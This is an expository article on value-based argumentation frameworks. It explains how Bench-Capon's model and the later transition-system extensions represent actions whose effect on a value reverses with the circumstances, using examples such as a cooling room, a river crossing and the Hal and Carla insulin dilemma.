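# Value-based argumentation frameworks and how they represent an action whose effect on a value changes with the circumstances

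## Arguments, values and audiences

A value-based argumentation framework is a formal model of a dispute about what to do. It lists the parties' arguments, records which ones conflict, and assigns a value to each. A value is a social or personal good, such as life, privacy or equality, that gives a reason for or against an action. An audience is a person or group with a particular ranking of the values. In the model, two audiences that consider the same arguments can reach different decisions because they rank the values differently. Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, introduced the frameworks in 2002. He and his colleagues have since applied them to court cases, medical treatment, moral dilemmas and public consultation on government policy.

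Linking actions to values is hard because the same action can promote a value in one state of affairs and demote it in another. This is a sign reversal. For example, a drug that thins the blood protects the life of a patient with a clot but endangers the life of a patient who is bleeding, so the same value gives a reason for using the drug in the first case and a reason against it in the second. Bench-Capon's basic framework has no direct way of recording a sign reversal because of how he constructed it.

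### Dung's frameworks

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, reduced a debate to a set of arguments and a relation that records which argument attacks which. He deliberately ignored the content of the arguments and considered only their place in the network of attacks.

In his own example, two people whose countries are at war argue over whose government is blocking negotiations. One says that his government cannot negotiate with a government that does not recognise it (i₁). The other replies that the first speaker's government does not recognise his either (a). The first speaker answers that the other government is a terrorist government (i₂), which would justify not recognising it. Arguments i₁ and a attack each other, i₂ attacks a, and nothing attacks i₂.

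Dung defines in stages which arguments someone can reasonably hold together. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member. It is admissible if, in addition, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. In the example, {a} is conflict-free but not admissible, because i₂ attacks a and a does not attack i₂. The sets {i₁}, {i₂} and {i₁, i₂} are all admissible. Since {i₁, i₂} contains the other two, it is the only preferred extension, and the first speaker has won the exchange.

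Without i₂, the framework contains only i₁ and a, which attack each other, so {i₁} and {a} are both preferred extensions. A credulous reasoner, who accepts whatever appears in at least one preferred extension, may accept either argument, while a sceptical reasoner, who accepts only what appears in all of them, accepts neither. Dung proved that every framework has at least one preferred extension, but it can be empty. For example, if three arguments each attack the next in a ring, only the empty set is admissible.

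### Why Bench-Capon added values

A tie of this kind is tolerable on a question of fact, where it means that the parties need more evidence. A decision about what to do may stay tied after all the evidence is in. *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, the 2002 paper by Bench-Capon that introduced the idea, uses income tax as an example. One person wants to raise it to promote social equality, and another opposes the rise because enterprise deserves its reward. The arguments conflict, but neither person has reason to withdraw, and each can grant that the other has a point. They rank the two values differently. Dung's framework leaves out the information that would explain the choice.

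Bench-Capon took the idea that an argument's force depends on its audience from Chaïm Perelman's work on rhetoric and law. Perelman held that people can disagree about a decision without any of them making a mistake in logic, because they may differ over which rule applies, which ends to consider, what the values mean or how to characterise the facts. In the fuller 2003 version, *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon applies this to the courtroom, where both sides may bring sound arguments and the judge still has to prefer one. The judge can make that preference rational by tying each argument to a purpose of the law and saying which purpose matters more.

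The philosopher John Searle gave a second reason to expect such disagreement. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009), in *Abstract Argumentation and Values*, report his view that perfectly rational agents with perfect information would still disagree, because they are likely to have different and inconsistent values. Searle explains this through what he calls direction of fit. A belief has to fit the world, and since there is only one world, a factual dispute has a right answer. When agents act, they try to make the world fit their desires, and many futures are possible. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, a 2021 handbook chapter, compare preferring equality to growth with preferring vanilla to chocolate ice cream, since the preference may surprise people but is not irrational.

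Values also affect which arguments persuade an audience. In the 1980s Margaret Thatcher's Conservative Party defended large tax cuts for the highly paid by saying that people deserved to keep more of what they earned. Bench-Capon and Atkinson observe that this argument was popular at party conferences full of high earners but unpopular in the country at large, where the party needed to argue instead that the benefits would trickle down to everyone.

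Searle also thought that people mostly work out the order of their preferences while reasoning about a decision, not beforehand. This fits less easily with the basic framework, which takes the ranking of values as an input. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, accept Searle's point and design a dialogue in which the participants settle their ranking as they defend the arguments they want to keep.

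### The definition

The 2003 version has five parts, written ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, P⟩:

- AR, a finite set of arguments;
- attacks, the relation recording which argument attacks which, where no argument attacks itself;
- V, a non-empty set of values;
- val, a function that assigns to each argument in AR one value in V, namely the value that accepting the argument would promote or defend;
- P, the set of possible audiences, each given by its ranking of V.

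The last element of the 2002 version was a single ranking of the values. Replacing it with a set of audiences made it possible to examine how different people see the same dispute. If every complete ranking counts as a possible audience, two values give two audiences, three give six, and five give 120.

An attack is now only a conflict, and whether it succeeds depends on who is judging. Argument A defeats argument B for audience p when two conditions hold: A attacks B, and p does not prefer B's value to A's value. In symbols, with ≻ₚ for "p prefers":

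defeatsₚ(A, B) if and only if attacks(A, B) and not (val(B) ≻ₚ val(A)).

An attack fails only if the audience strictly prefers the attacked argument's value to the attacker's. If both arguments have the same value, or the audience has no preference between their values, the attack succeeds. The formal definition in the 2021 chapter misprints this condition by comparing the two arguments instead of their values. The papers of 2002, 2003, 2007 and 2009 give it correctly, as does *From Contexts to Values* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026), which restates it for audiences that rank every value.

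The other definitions are the same as Dung's, with "defeats" in place of "attacks". To find out what an audience accepts, one deletes the attacks that fail for that audience and computes the preferred extensions of the remaining framework.

Factual arguments need special treatment because facts don't depend on an audience's values. A strike stops the trains however much the audience values comfort. Bench-Capon therefore treats fact (later papers call it truth) as one more value and requires every audience to rank it first. A factual objection then defeats any argument it attacks, unless another factual argument defeats the objection.

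### The holiday and the car

Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate defeat with a choice between a holiday and a new car. Sarah cannot both buy the car and go on holiday, which is an objection to the holiday. She prefers the holiday and can make do with her present car, so the objection does not defeat the argument for going. For Jeremy, who loves cars, the same objection succeeds and he rejects the holiday.

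Let H be the argument for the holiday and C the argument for the car. The chapter doesn't name their values, so this example uses relaxation for H and motoring for C. Suppose first that the model contains one attack, from C to H. Jeremy ranks motoring above relaxation, so for him C defeats H and the only preferred extension is {C}. Sarah ranks relaxation above motoring, so the attack fails and, with no defeats, her preferred extension is {H, C}.

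Sarah can accept both arguments even though she cannot have both the car and the holiday, because accepting an argument is not the same as acting on it. Bench-Capon and colleagues read such a set as "even though y, I will accept x", so here Sarah will go on holiday even though a new car would be nice. Under their rule, she acts only on arguments in the preferred extension that do not fail in any of their attacks. C's attack on H fails, so she acts on H.

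One could also say that paying for either the holiday or the car rules out the other, and record an attack in each direction. Exactly one of the two attacks then succeeds for each person.

| Attacks in the model | No values (Dung) | Sarah | Jeremy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C attacks H | {C} | {H, C}, acts on H | {C} |
| C and H attack each other | {H} or {C} | {H} | {C} |

When two arguments attack each other, Dung's framework gives two preferred extensions and no way to choose between them. Sarah's and Jeremy's rankings of the values each select one. When only one argument attacks the other, Sarah's ranking lets her keep an argument that everyone would have to give up under Dung's framework.

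### Objective and subjective acceptance

Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, however that audience ranks the values, and subjectively acceptable if at least one audience does. In practice, he and his colleagues use "subjectively acceptable" only for arguments that some audiences accept and others reject. An argument that no audience can accept is indefensible. When C and H attack each other, both are subjectively acceptable. When only C attacks H, nothing attacks C, so C is objectively acceptable, even though Sarah will not buy the car. "Objective" here means only that no ranking gives an audience a reason to reject the argument.

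An unattacked argument is trivially objectively acceptable, but an attacked argument can also survive every ranking of the values. Consider a ring in which p attacks q, q attacks r and r attacks p, where p and q promote enterprise and r promotes equality. If an audience ranks equality first, q's attack on r fails. Then r defeats p, which leaves q acceptable, giving {q, r}. If an audience ranks enterprise first, r's attack on p fails, so p defeats q, r's only attacker, giving {p, r}. Both audiences accept r, whereas Dung's framework, which has no values, accepts none of the three arguments.

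This was the main result of the 2002 paper, and it is why Bench-Capon thinks persuasion is possible between people who will never agree on their priorities. A speaker who can show that an argument is objectively acceptable does not have to change anyone's ranking. But Bench-Capon notes that an argument with an attacker can be objectively acceptable only if there are fewer values than arguments. If each argument had its own value, there would always be some audience that ranked the attacker's value highest.

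Values can also rule out an argument that would be accepted without them. Bench-Capon and colleagues construct a case in which an argument x has two attackers, y and z, while u attacks y and w attacks z. Dung's framework accepts u, w and x, because u and w defeat x's attackers. In the example, u and z promote one value, and y and w promote another. If an audience prefers the value of u and z, w's attack on z fails and z defeats x. If it prefers the other value, u's attack on y fails and y defeats x. Since x is defeated under either ranking, it is indefensible.

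These categories can be slow to compute because there are many possible rankings. For a single audience that ranks all the values, and with one restriction on the attacks, computing time grows only in proportion to the number of arguments and attacks. Considering all audiences is much harder. Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that deciding whether some audience accepts an argument is NP-complete, and that deciding whether every audience accepts it is coNP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in all cases. Bench-Capon replied in 2003 that real disputes tend to involve few values. With two values, the calculation is run only twice, once for each ranking.

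### When an audience has exactly one answer

The restriction is that no cycle of attacks may consist entirely of arguments that promote the same value. A cycle is a chain of attacks that leads back to the argument where it started. By the theorem, each audience then has exactly one preferred extension, and it is not empty. Credulous and sceptical reasoners therefore accept the same arguments, and there are no ties.

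The proof starts with any audience and any cycle of attacks. By assumption, the arguments in the cycle have at least two values between them. Somewhere in the cycle, an argument with the audience's lowest-ranked of these values must therefore attack an argument with a different value, which the audience prefers. That attack fails, and removing it breaks the cycle. This is true of every cycle, so the remaining defeats contain no cycles.

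Dung had already shown that a finite framework without cycles has exactly one preferred extension, which is easy to construct. Some arguments must have no defeaters, since otherwise one could trace defeats backwards forever, which in a finite set requires a cycle. To construct the extension, one accepts those arguments, discards the arguments they defeat, and repeats the process with the rest until none are left. The extension is never empty because the first step always accepts at least one argument.

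The proof requires an audience that ranks every pair of values. Bench-Capon's 2003 definition lets an audience leave some pairs unranked, and the theorem can fail for such an audience. If Sarah had no preference between relaxation and motoring, both attacks in the mutual version would succeed and she would again have two preferred extensions. The 2007 paper makes the requirement explicit.

The ban on cycles of attack among arguments with the same value guarantees each audience a single preferred extension. Bench-Capon regards such a cycle as a sign of faulty reasoning. With an odd number of arguments it is a paradox, and with an even number it is a dilemma that the parties ought to settle before they argue about action. Yet two different ways of serving the same value are enough to create a cycle, and it is hard to see a fault in the one in Bench-Capon and Atkinson's own example from 2009.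 Trevor and Katie are travelling from Liverpool to Paris for a conference. The train is more comfortable, the plane is faster, and both of them would be bored alone. Avoiding boredom therefore supports an argument that they should both take the train and another that they should both fly, and the two arguments attack each other. Trevor ranks avoiding boredom first, then speed, then comfort, so he has two preferred extensions, one with both of them on the train and one with both on the plane. Katie ranks comfort first and speed last. Her concern for comfort eliminates the joint flight, so she has a single preferred extension despite the cycle.

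### Two ways for audiences to disagree

In the 2003 paper, Bench-Capon says that an argument about what to do usually holds that an action should be performed in certain circumstances because it would promote some good. An opponent can reply that the circumstances do not obtain, that the action would not promote the good in those circumstances, that another action would promote the same good, that the good is not worth promoting, or that a competing action would promote something more important. Bench-Capon then assumes that all parties accept the values as worth promoting and concentrates on their relative weight. In his summary, he adds that the parties agree on which arguments to consider and which of them attack which others.

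The definition allows many rankings, one for each audience in P, but only one function val, which all audiences share. This works for Sarah and Jeremy, who differ only in how they rank relaxation and motoring. But a third person, Ruth, might care about relaxation as much as Sarah does and find holidays exhausting. She would reject H because she thinks a holiday would not promote relaxation. No ranking can represent this disagreement, because moving relaxation down her list would misdescribe what she wants and weaken every other argument that appeals to relaxation, including ones she agrees with.

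Adding factual arguments about whether holidays are relaxing would not let the model represent Ruth and Sarah as disagreeing on that question. An argument that holidays are not relaxing would defeat H for Sarah too, because every audience ranks truth first. A contrary factual argument would counter it only by creating a cycle within truth, and every audience would then face the same unresolved question of fact.

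The function val also cannot represent sign reversal, because it maps each argument to the name of a value without recording the circumstances or whether the action promotes or demotes that value. To represent the blood-thinning drug, the modeller has to write one argument for the patient with a clot and another for the patient who is bleeding, and has to know beforehand which applies. Atkinson and Bench-Capon later moved this information out of the arguments and into value labels on the transitions between states.

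Other work has relaxed val in different ways. *Preference-based argumentation* (Kaci and van der Torre, 2008) lets an argument promote several values but considers one audience at a time, so disagreements between audiences about what an argument promotes do not arise. *Arguments About Values* (Verheij, 2013) addresses how to model arguments about which values an outcome promotes or demotes. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) comes closest to representing Ruth's case. Its counterpart to val takes an agent, a value and a proposition, and returns the degree to which that agent thinks the proposition promotes or violates the value, so Ruth and Sarah can each have their own entry for holidays and relaxation.

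## Describing the situation and labelling its value effects

The parties have to describe the situation before they can label transitions with values and write arguments about it. *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2007) divides a decision into three stages. In problem formulation, the parties settle which facts, actions and values matter, and build a model of the possible states and the transitions between them. In epistemic reasoning, they work out which state they are in and what the other people involved are likely to do. In action selection, they draw arguments from the model and judge them by how each party ranks the values.

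The model extends the action-based alternating transition system (AATS), which the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek published in 2005 for studying rules that restrict what agents may do. An AATS describes what each agent can do in each state and what happens as a result, but nothing in it makes one result better than another. Atkinson and Bench-Capon added values and call the extended version an AATS+V.

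### The parts of the model

In a constructed example, a room starts at 27 degrees and cools by 4 degrees whenever its occupant opens the window for ten minutes. Her ideal temperature is 21 degrees, and comfort here means closeness to 21.

| Part | Symbol | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| States | Q | q₂₇, q₂₃, q₁₉ and q₁₅, one for each temperature |
| Initial state | q₀ | q₂₇ |
| Agents | Ag | the occupant |
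| Actions of agent i | Acᵢ | open, wait |
| Preconditions: the states in which an action is possible | ρ | ρ(open) = {q₂₇, q₂₃, q₁₉}; ρ(wait) = all four states |
| Joint actions: one action by each agent | J | open, wait |
| Transition function: the state that follows a joint action | τ | τ(q₂₇, open) = q₂₃; τ(q₂₇, wait) = q₂₇ |
| Propositions | Φ | "it is 27 degrees", "it is 23 degrees" and so on |
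| Interpretation: the propositions true in a state | π | π(q₂₇) = {"it is 27 degrees"} |
| Values | V | comfort |
| Valuation function | δ | δ(q₂₇, q₂₃, comfort) is + |

The occupant cannot open the window at 15 degrees only because that is the lowest temperature in the model. Real rooms get colder, and the modeller has to decide which states are worth including.

With one agent, a joint action is just that agent's action, but with several it includes an action from each. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *States, Goals and Values* uses an example from Wooldridge and van der Hoek in which two trains run on separate circular tracks that share a narrow tunnel. Each train is away from the tunnel, waiting to enter it or inside it, which gives nine states, and at each step it either moves or idles. Suppose both are waiting and the eastbound train moves. It enters the tunnel safely if the westbound train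 idles, but they crash if the westbound train moves too. The next state therefore depends on both trains' actions, so τ takes the pair as input.

The actions in a joint action happen together, but the agents need not be cooperating, as the trains example shows. Wooldridge and van der Hoek require every agent to have the option of doing nothing and allow nobody to do two things at once, so a joint action always contains exactly one action per agent, as Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out in *Taking the Long View*. In *Computational Modelling of Practical Reasoning Using Transition Diagrams*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Al-Abdulkarim (2016) describe representing chance by adding a special agent, usually called "nature", whose action decides which state comes next. Tossing a coin is then a joint action by the person who tosses it and by nature, which determines whether it lands heads or tails.

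The valuation function has this form:

δ : Q × Q × V → {+, −, =}

The valuation function takes the state before a transition, the state after it and a value. It returns + if the transition promotes the value, − if it demotes the value and = if it leaves the value unaffected. In 2007 Atkinson and Bench-Capon gave each agent its own set of values, which could overlap with other agents' sets. Their handbook chapter uses a single set V for all agents.

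### Sign reversal in the room

The occupant's ideal temperature is 21 degrees. Opening the window when the room is at 27 cools it to 23, which is 2 degrees from the ideal instead of 6, so the transition promotes comfort and is labelled +. Opening the window again cools the room from 23 to 19. Both temperatures are 2 degrees from the ideal, so comfort is unchanged and the label is =. A third opening cools the room from 19 to 15, which is 6 degrees from the ideal, so the transition demotes comfort and is labelled −. The labels differ only because the starting state differs, since the occupant's ideal and how much she cares about comfort stay the same throughout.

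Suppose the modeller had instead put the label on the action, as in "opening promotes comfort". A function from actions and values to labels returns only one label for opening and comfort, but the room example requires three, so any label she chooses will be wrong in two of the three cases. She could split the action into "opening the window when it is hot" and "opening the window when it is cold", but that would write the starting state into the action's name, which is the same workaround that the basic framework required for the blood-thinning drug.

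Labels on states would fail too, because a state's effect on a value depends on the state before it. A room at 23 degrees is an improvement on 27 but not on 19, so q₂₃ would need the label + when reached from 27 and = when reached from 19. Atkinson and Bench-Capon similarly note that reaching a state in which one has 100 in money promotes wealth only if one had less before.

A modeller could give each state a number, such as the distance of its temperature from 21, and calculate the label from the difference between two states' numbers. The numbers would also record the size of the effect, which +, − and = leave out. Morgan and Wyner's *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* surveyed 57 articles and listed 36 that treat each value as a named item, including the papers on the AATS+V. It listed 12 that instead use functions, which typically take a state and return a number for a value.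 Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that δ could also return numbers. But temperature is unusually easy to measure, and for privacy or friendship a modeller may be able to defend only a plus or a minus.

The labels also depend on how finely the modeller divides the states. Suppose the model of the room had only two states, "warm" above 21 degrees and "cool" below. Cooling from 27 to 23 and heating from 27 to 31 would then both be transitions from warm to warm. The first promotes comfort and the second demotes it, but δ would have to give them the same label. If the modeller leaves out the fact on which a sign reversal depends, the model cannot represent the reversal, and a reader cannot detect the omission from the model alone.

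### Other people's actions and other people's labels

An action's label can depend on what another agent does at the same time, as well as on the starting state. Suppose a colleague in the room can turn on a heater that adds 8 degrees in ten minutes, and the model has a fifth state for 31 degrees. If he turns it on while the occupant has the window open, the room ends up 4 degrees warmer instead of 4 degrees cooler.

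| Room at the start | After opening the window | Comfort | After opening the window with the heater on | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 23 | + | 31 | − |
| 23 | 19 | = | 27 | − |
| 19 | 15 | − | 23 | = |

At 27 degrees, opening the window promotes comfort if the colleague leaves the heater off and demotes it if he turns it on, even though the occupant's action and the initial state are the same in both cases. Similarly, the eastbound train's move into the tunnel demotes safety only if the other train moves too. An agent who doesn't know what the others will do therefore doesn't know which label her action will get, even if the model is complete and correct. This problem is more serious when the other agents are citizens responding to a policy or players in an economic game.

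The label can also differ between people because their δ differs. The transition from 23 to 19 degrees is neutral for the occupant. It promotes comfort for a visitor who is most comfortable at 17 degrees, because the distance from the ideal falls from 6 to 2, and demotes comfort for a visitor who is most comfortable at 25, because the distance rises from 2 to 6. Even if all three rank comfort above every other value, they will still disagree about the window.

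Sarah and Ruth, who care equally about relaxation, can now give the holiday opposite labels, a disagreement that the shared function val could not represent. But δ as defined has no parameter for the agent, so each needs her own copy of the model. Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrated this in 2007 with two agents, i and k. Agent i describes each state with three propositions and agent k with two, so i distinguishes states that k treats as one. On the transition between two states that they both recognise, i gives a value a plus and k gives it a minus.

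The example doesn't explain why i and k disagree, and the original model gives them no way to explain it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon later listed this among the model's limitations, noting that agents could label transitions differently but that the labels came with no justification in terms of what had changed. In the room, the justification is the distance from an ideal temperature, which the AATS+V doesn't record. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's remedy was to replace the labels with rules that generate them.

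### Two actions that lead to the same state

The function δ takes two states and a value as inputs, but not the joint action. It must therefore return the same labels for any two joint actions that lead from the same state to the same next state. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009) state in *Action-State Semantics for Practical Reasoning* that a transition between two given states affects a value in the same way, whichever joint action brings it about.

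Suppose a host wants her last guest to go home. She can tell him truthfully that she is tired, or tell him falsely that the last train leaves in ten minutes, and he will go either way. If the states record only whether the guest is there, both remarks produce the same transition, so the modeller cannot label the lie as demoting honesty without labelling the truth the same way. If the modeller adds the proposition "the host has lied to the guest", the remarks lead to different states, and only the transition to the state where she has lied is labelled with a minus for honesty.

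This repair is reasonable for a lie, which leaves the guest with a false belief and may mean the host has to keep up the story. It is less convincing for things people do for their own sake. Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe a man waiting on a platform with a novel he is looking forward to reading and a student's draft thesis he is not. Reading the novel promotes enjoyment and reading the thesis promotes duty. If the train doesn't come, either action leaves him on the platform with no train, so both are transitions from that state to itself. To tell them apart, the states would need propositions such as "he has read chapter 1 of the novel". Bench-Capon and Atkinson object that this multiplies the states and misdescribes the value, because he enjoys the reading, not the fact of having read a chapter.

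The proposed extended valuation function, δ*, can label both the step from one state to the next, as before, and the step from a state to the joint action performed in it. When a man reads his novel on the platform and catches his train, δ* puts a plus for enjoyment on the step to the action and a plus for punctuality on the step to the new state. Since δ* still takes the starting state as an input, it can represent sign reversals of both kinds. For example, the man might enjoy his novel on a quiet platform but not on a crowded one.

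Atkinson and Bench-Capon make a simpler addition in *Taking the Long View*. In their example, Tom enjoys fishing and Dick does not. Whichever of them fishes while the other does nothing, they end up with fish, but only Tom's fishing promotes pleasure. To record this, they keep δ and add a function ε, which takes a joint action and a value and returns a label. Unlike δ*, ε does not take the starting state as an input, so if Tom likes fishing in sunshine and hates it in the rain, ε still gives both days the same label. For effects that belong to the action itself, and only for those, the label is therefore fixed again, as in the entry "opening promotes comfort".

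A third version, from outside the Liverpool group, is in Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022). *Value-based Practical Reasoning* attaches labels to triples of a state, an action and the state that follows. Its example is a robot going to a pharmacy to buy medicine for its user. The robot can take a short cut through the neighbour's garden, which demotes the neighbour's privacy, or use the ordinary path, which promotes it. Later it can cross the road at the crosswalk, which promotes safety, or elsewhere, which demotes it. If two of these actions linked the same two states, they could still have different labels, because each label applies to the action as well as the states.

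| Version | What the label depends on | Can two actions linking the same states differ? | Can one action differ between starting states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | state before, state after | no | yes |
| ε | joint action | yes | no |
| δ* | state before, then either the state after or the joint action | yes | yes |
| Luo and colleagues | state before, action, state after | yes | yes |

Luo and colleagues model only one agent, but their idea also works for several. In an AATS, τ gives at most one next state for each state and joint action. A label that depended on the starting state and the joint action could therefore express every distinction that δ can, since those two determine the next state. It would also distinguish the host's lie from her honest remark without any new propositions.

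For each value, they list the transitions that promote it and, separately, the transitions that demote it. Nothing in the definition prevents a transition from appearing in both lists. That would suit a transition that is good for a value in one respect and bad for it in another, such as a move that brings someone closer to one friend and further from another. Because δ gives each transition only one of three labels for a value, the modeller has to choose one or split the value in two.

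### Effects that depend on what happened earlier

The labels δ assigns also depend on the past only through the states before and after the transition. If people can reach a state by several routes, what they do next gets the same labels whichever route they took. The labels therefore cannot represent an effect that depends on the route unless the state records the route.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's own example includes an action whose effect on a value changes with the circumstances. A farmer has to get a chicken, a bag of seeds and his dog across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of them. If he leaves the chicken with the seeds, it will eat them, and if he leaves it with the dog, the dog will eat it. In the version in their handbook chapter, he starts on the left bank. He ranks keeping the chicken and the seeds first, then progress, then friendship, which he promotes by travelling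 with the dog.

Rowing an item to the right bank promotes progress, and returning to an earlier state demotes it. Bringing an item back to the left bank is a smaller setback, because it may be part of the solution. Since a minus label doesn't show how much an action demotes a value, the smaller setback is treated as a separate value, ranked just below progress.

With these labels the farmer can solve the puzzle by looking only one move ahead. At the start, rowing the dog across would promote progress and friendship, but he would lose the seeds. If he rowed the seeds across, he would lose the chicken. Rowing the chicken across is the only move that promotes a value without demoting one he prefers. He then rows back alone, since bringing the chicken back or staying put would return him to an earlier state. Now he can safely move either the dog or the seeds, because the chicken is on the other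 side. He takes the dog, which promotes friendship as well as progress. Then he brings the chicken back, takes the seeds over, returns alone and fetches the chicken.

δ can label the same action differently in different states. Rowing the dog at the start demotes the farmer's possession of the seeds, but two moves later it doesn't affect that value, because the state records that the chicken is in a different place.

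However, δ cannot represent the rule that returning to an earlier state demotes progress. Suppose the farmer rows the chicken across, rows it back and rows it across again. His first and third crossings both begin with everything on the left bank and end with him and the chicken on the right. The first crossing promotes progress, but the third demotes it because he has already visited the state it leads to. δ has the same inputs for both crossings, so it cannot return a plus for one and a minus for the other. Adding the joint action to the inputs doesn't help, because he does the same thing both times.

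The conflict never arises in the published solution because the farmer chooses correctly from the start and never repeats a crossing. But the rule is meant to stop him repeating crossings, and he needs it most after he has made a mistake.

The modeller also cannot fix this by adding the single proposition "the farmer has been here before". The transition function τ would have to set that proposition to true or false on each arrival, which requires information about where the farmer had been, just as δ does. But τ determines the next state from only the current state and the joint action.

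Recording the time isn't enough either. Bench-Capon and Atkinson criticise the 2007 model for limiting time to a single step, and their own version attaches a time to every state. Yet after two steps the farmer may be on the left bank with all his possessions either because he rowed the chicken over and back or because he sat still twice. The state and the time are the same in both cases, but if he now rows the chicken across, he revisits a state in the first case and reaches a new one in the second. Their version defines a history as a sequence of linked states and actions, but δ* doesn't take a history as an input.

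The labelling works if each state includes a list of the arrangements that the farmer has already tried. There are ten arrangements in which nothing gets eaten. Combining each of them with every set of earlier arrangements he could have passed through to reach it gives 213 states. The crossing that was one transition is now many transitions, and each can have its own label.

Some effects of the past are easier to represent. If someone has promised to come to a dinner, staying at home demotes trustworthiness, but not otherwise. Labelling this effect requires only one proposition about the past, "she has promised to come". The farmer's rule requires much more history because it depends on every state he has been in.

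## Building and judging the arguments in the insulin case

### Turning value labels into arguments

A value label records what a transition does to a value, but someone still has to turn that into a reason for acting. Atkinson and Bench-Capon take the form of that reason from the philosopher Douglas Walton, who described common patterns of everyday reasoning called argumentation schemes. An argument that fits a scheme is presumptive, meaning that people may accept its conclusion until someone raises an objection they can't answer.

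In Walton's scheme for deciding what to do, an agent with a goal ought to perform an action that is sufficient to achieve it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon object that this gives no basis for choosing between two sufficient actions. If a traveller has to be in London at 4.15, the 2.30 train and an earlier one will both get her there, so the scheme supports them equally. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore split Walton's goal into three parts: the state the action brings about, the feature of that state the agent wants, and the value that explains why the agent wants it. Each part of the resulting practical reasoning scheme corresponds to something in the AATS+V.

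| Part of the argument | In the AATS+V | In the room |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | the current state, q | It is 27 degrees, |
| Action | the agent's part in a joint action, j | so the occupant should open the window, |
| New circumstances | the next state, q′ = τ(q, j) | which will bring the room to q₂₃, |
| Goal | a proposition that is true in only one of q and q′ | where "it is 23 degrees" is true, |
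| Value | δ(q, q′, v) is + | and this will promote comfort. |

The scheme also has a negative form, which gives a reason to avoid a transition labelled minus. At 19 degrees, opening the window would cool the room to 15 and demote comfort, so the occupant should keep it closed. At 23 degrees the label is =, so comfort gives her no argument for or against opening it. When the sign in δ reverses between states, the scheme produces an argument for an action in one state and against the same action in another. The two arguments about the window don't conflict, because each includes the circumstances in which it applies.

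Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat all the arguments alike once they are built, whether they came from a plus or a minus sign. The function val still assigns each argument only the name of a value, and the sign is reflected in what the argument recommends.

### The seventeen critical questions

An opponent can challenge any part of the argument using the seventeen critical questions that Atkinson and Bench-Capon list. They assign each question to one of the three stages of a decision.

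| Stage | Critical questions |
|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | 2: Would the action lead to the state claimed? 3: Would that state include the goal? 4: Would the goal promote the value? 12–15: Are the circumstances, the action, the new circumstances and the goal possible? 16: Is the value a legitimate one? |
| Settling the facts | 1: Are the circumstances as described? 17: Could other people's actions lead to a different state? |
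| Choosing the action | 5–7: Could another action reach the same state, achieve the same goal or promote the same value? 8: Would a side effect demote the same value? 9: Would a side effect demote another value? 10: Would the action promote another value too? 11: Would it rule out an action that promotes another value? |

Questions about the formulation show that the parties have built different models. Once they agree on a model and on the facts, they will generate the same arguments and can differ only over how to rank the values. Question 10 is unusual because it supports the action but challenges the stated reason for it by offering a different one.

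Six of the questions can show that an action would affect a value differently from how its supporter claims. Question 1 does this by correcting the starting state. Suppose the occupant wants to open the window because she thinks it is 27 degrees, but her colleague sees on the thermometer that it is 19. The temperature is then a reason against opening the window.

The formal version of question 1 does not cover this case. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's definition requires both that the actual state differs from the one described and that the action is impossible in the actual state. The occupant can open the window at 19 degrees, so the second condition fails. In every sign reversal the action is possible in both states, so the formal question does not cover the factual mistakes that would reverse a label. Their own illustration requires only a disagreement about the current state, and dropping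 the second condition would make the definition match it.

An opponent who asks question 2 accepts the starting state but disputes where the action leads. If the air outside is hotter than the room, opening the window when the room is at 27 degrees might warm it to 31 and demote comfort. In a stronger variant, the opponent also says which state would result.

In question 4, the parties agree on both states but dispute the transition's label. One party denies that the transition promotes the value and, in the stronger form, also claims that it demotes the value. The visitors whose ideal temperatures are 17 and 25 degrees disagree in this way about opening the window at 23, although both are right about the temperature.

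Question 8 concerns a side effect on the same value, as when an open window cools a hot room but lets in a draught. The formal version requires a minus for comfort on the same transition that the original argument requires to have a plus. Since δ gives each transition one label per value, no single model can satisfy both. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's example, the plus comes from one agent's model and the minus from another's, which makes question 8 hard to distinguish from the stronger form of question 4. A modeller who wants both effects in one model has to treat them as effects on different values.

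Objections that an action demotes another value fall under question 9. If opening the window lets in traffic noise, the transition promotes comfort but demotes quiet, and which value prevails depends on how the audience ranks them. If the road is busy only at rush hour, the objection can be raised only in states where it is rush hour.

Question 17 arises because the next state depends on everyone's actions, including whether the occupant's colleague turns on the heater. Atkinson and Bench-Capon had earlier treated this as a case of question 2. They separated the two because they need different replies, and a supporter can answer question 17 by explaining why the other person has an interest in cooperating. The question was originally whether the other agent was guaranteed to play its part. In the handbook chapter, it is whether others could bring about a different state, which also covers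 people who have no part in the plan.

### Hal, Carla and the four starting states

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning* presents a full case. Hal and Carla are both diabetic. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die unless he gets some at once. Carla has insulin at home, but Hal doesn't have permission to enter her house. She will need the insulin later, although there is time to replace it if somebody can pay.

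The legal theorists Coleman and Christie had disagreed about this case. Coleman thought Hal may take the insulin but should compensate Carla. Christie replied that Hal would be justified in taking it even if he were penniless, since nobody should die because of poverty, and concluded that he cannot have a duty to compensate her even when he can afford it.

Bench-Capon had already used the dilemma in 2002. *Have a break from making decisions, have a MARS* (2021) follows that version and gives Hal two options, taking the insulin or not taking it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon also include what happens after Hal's choice, because the consequences for Carla depend on who can pay for more insulin.

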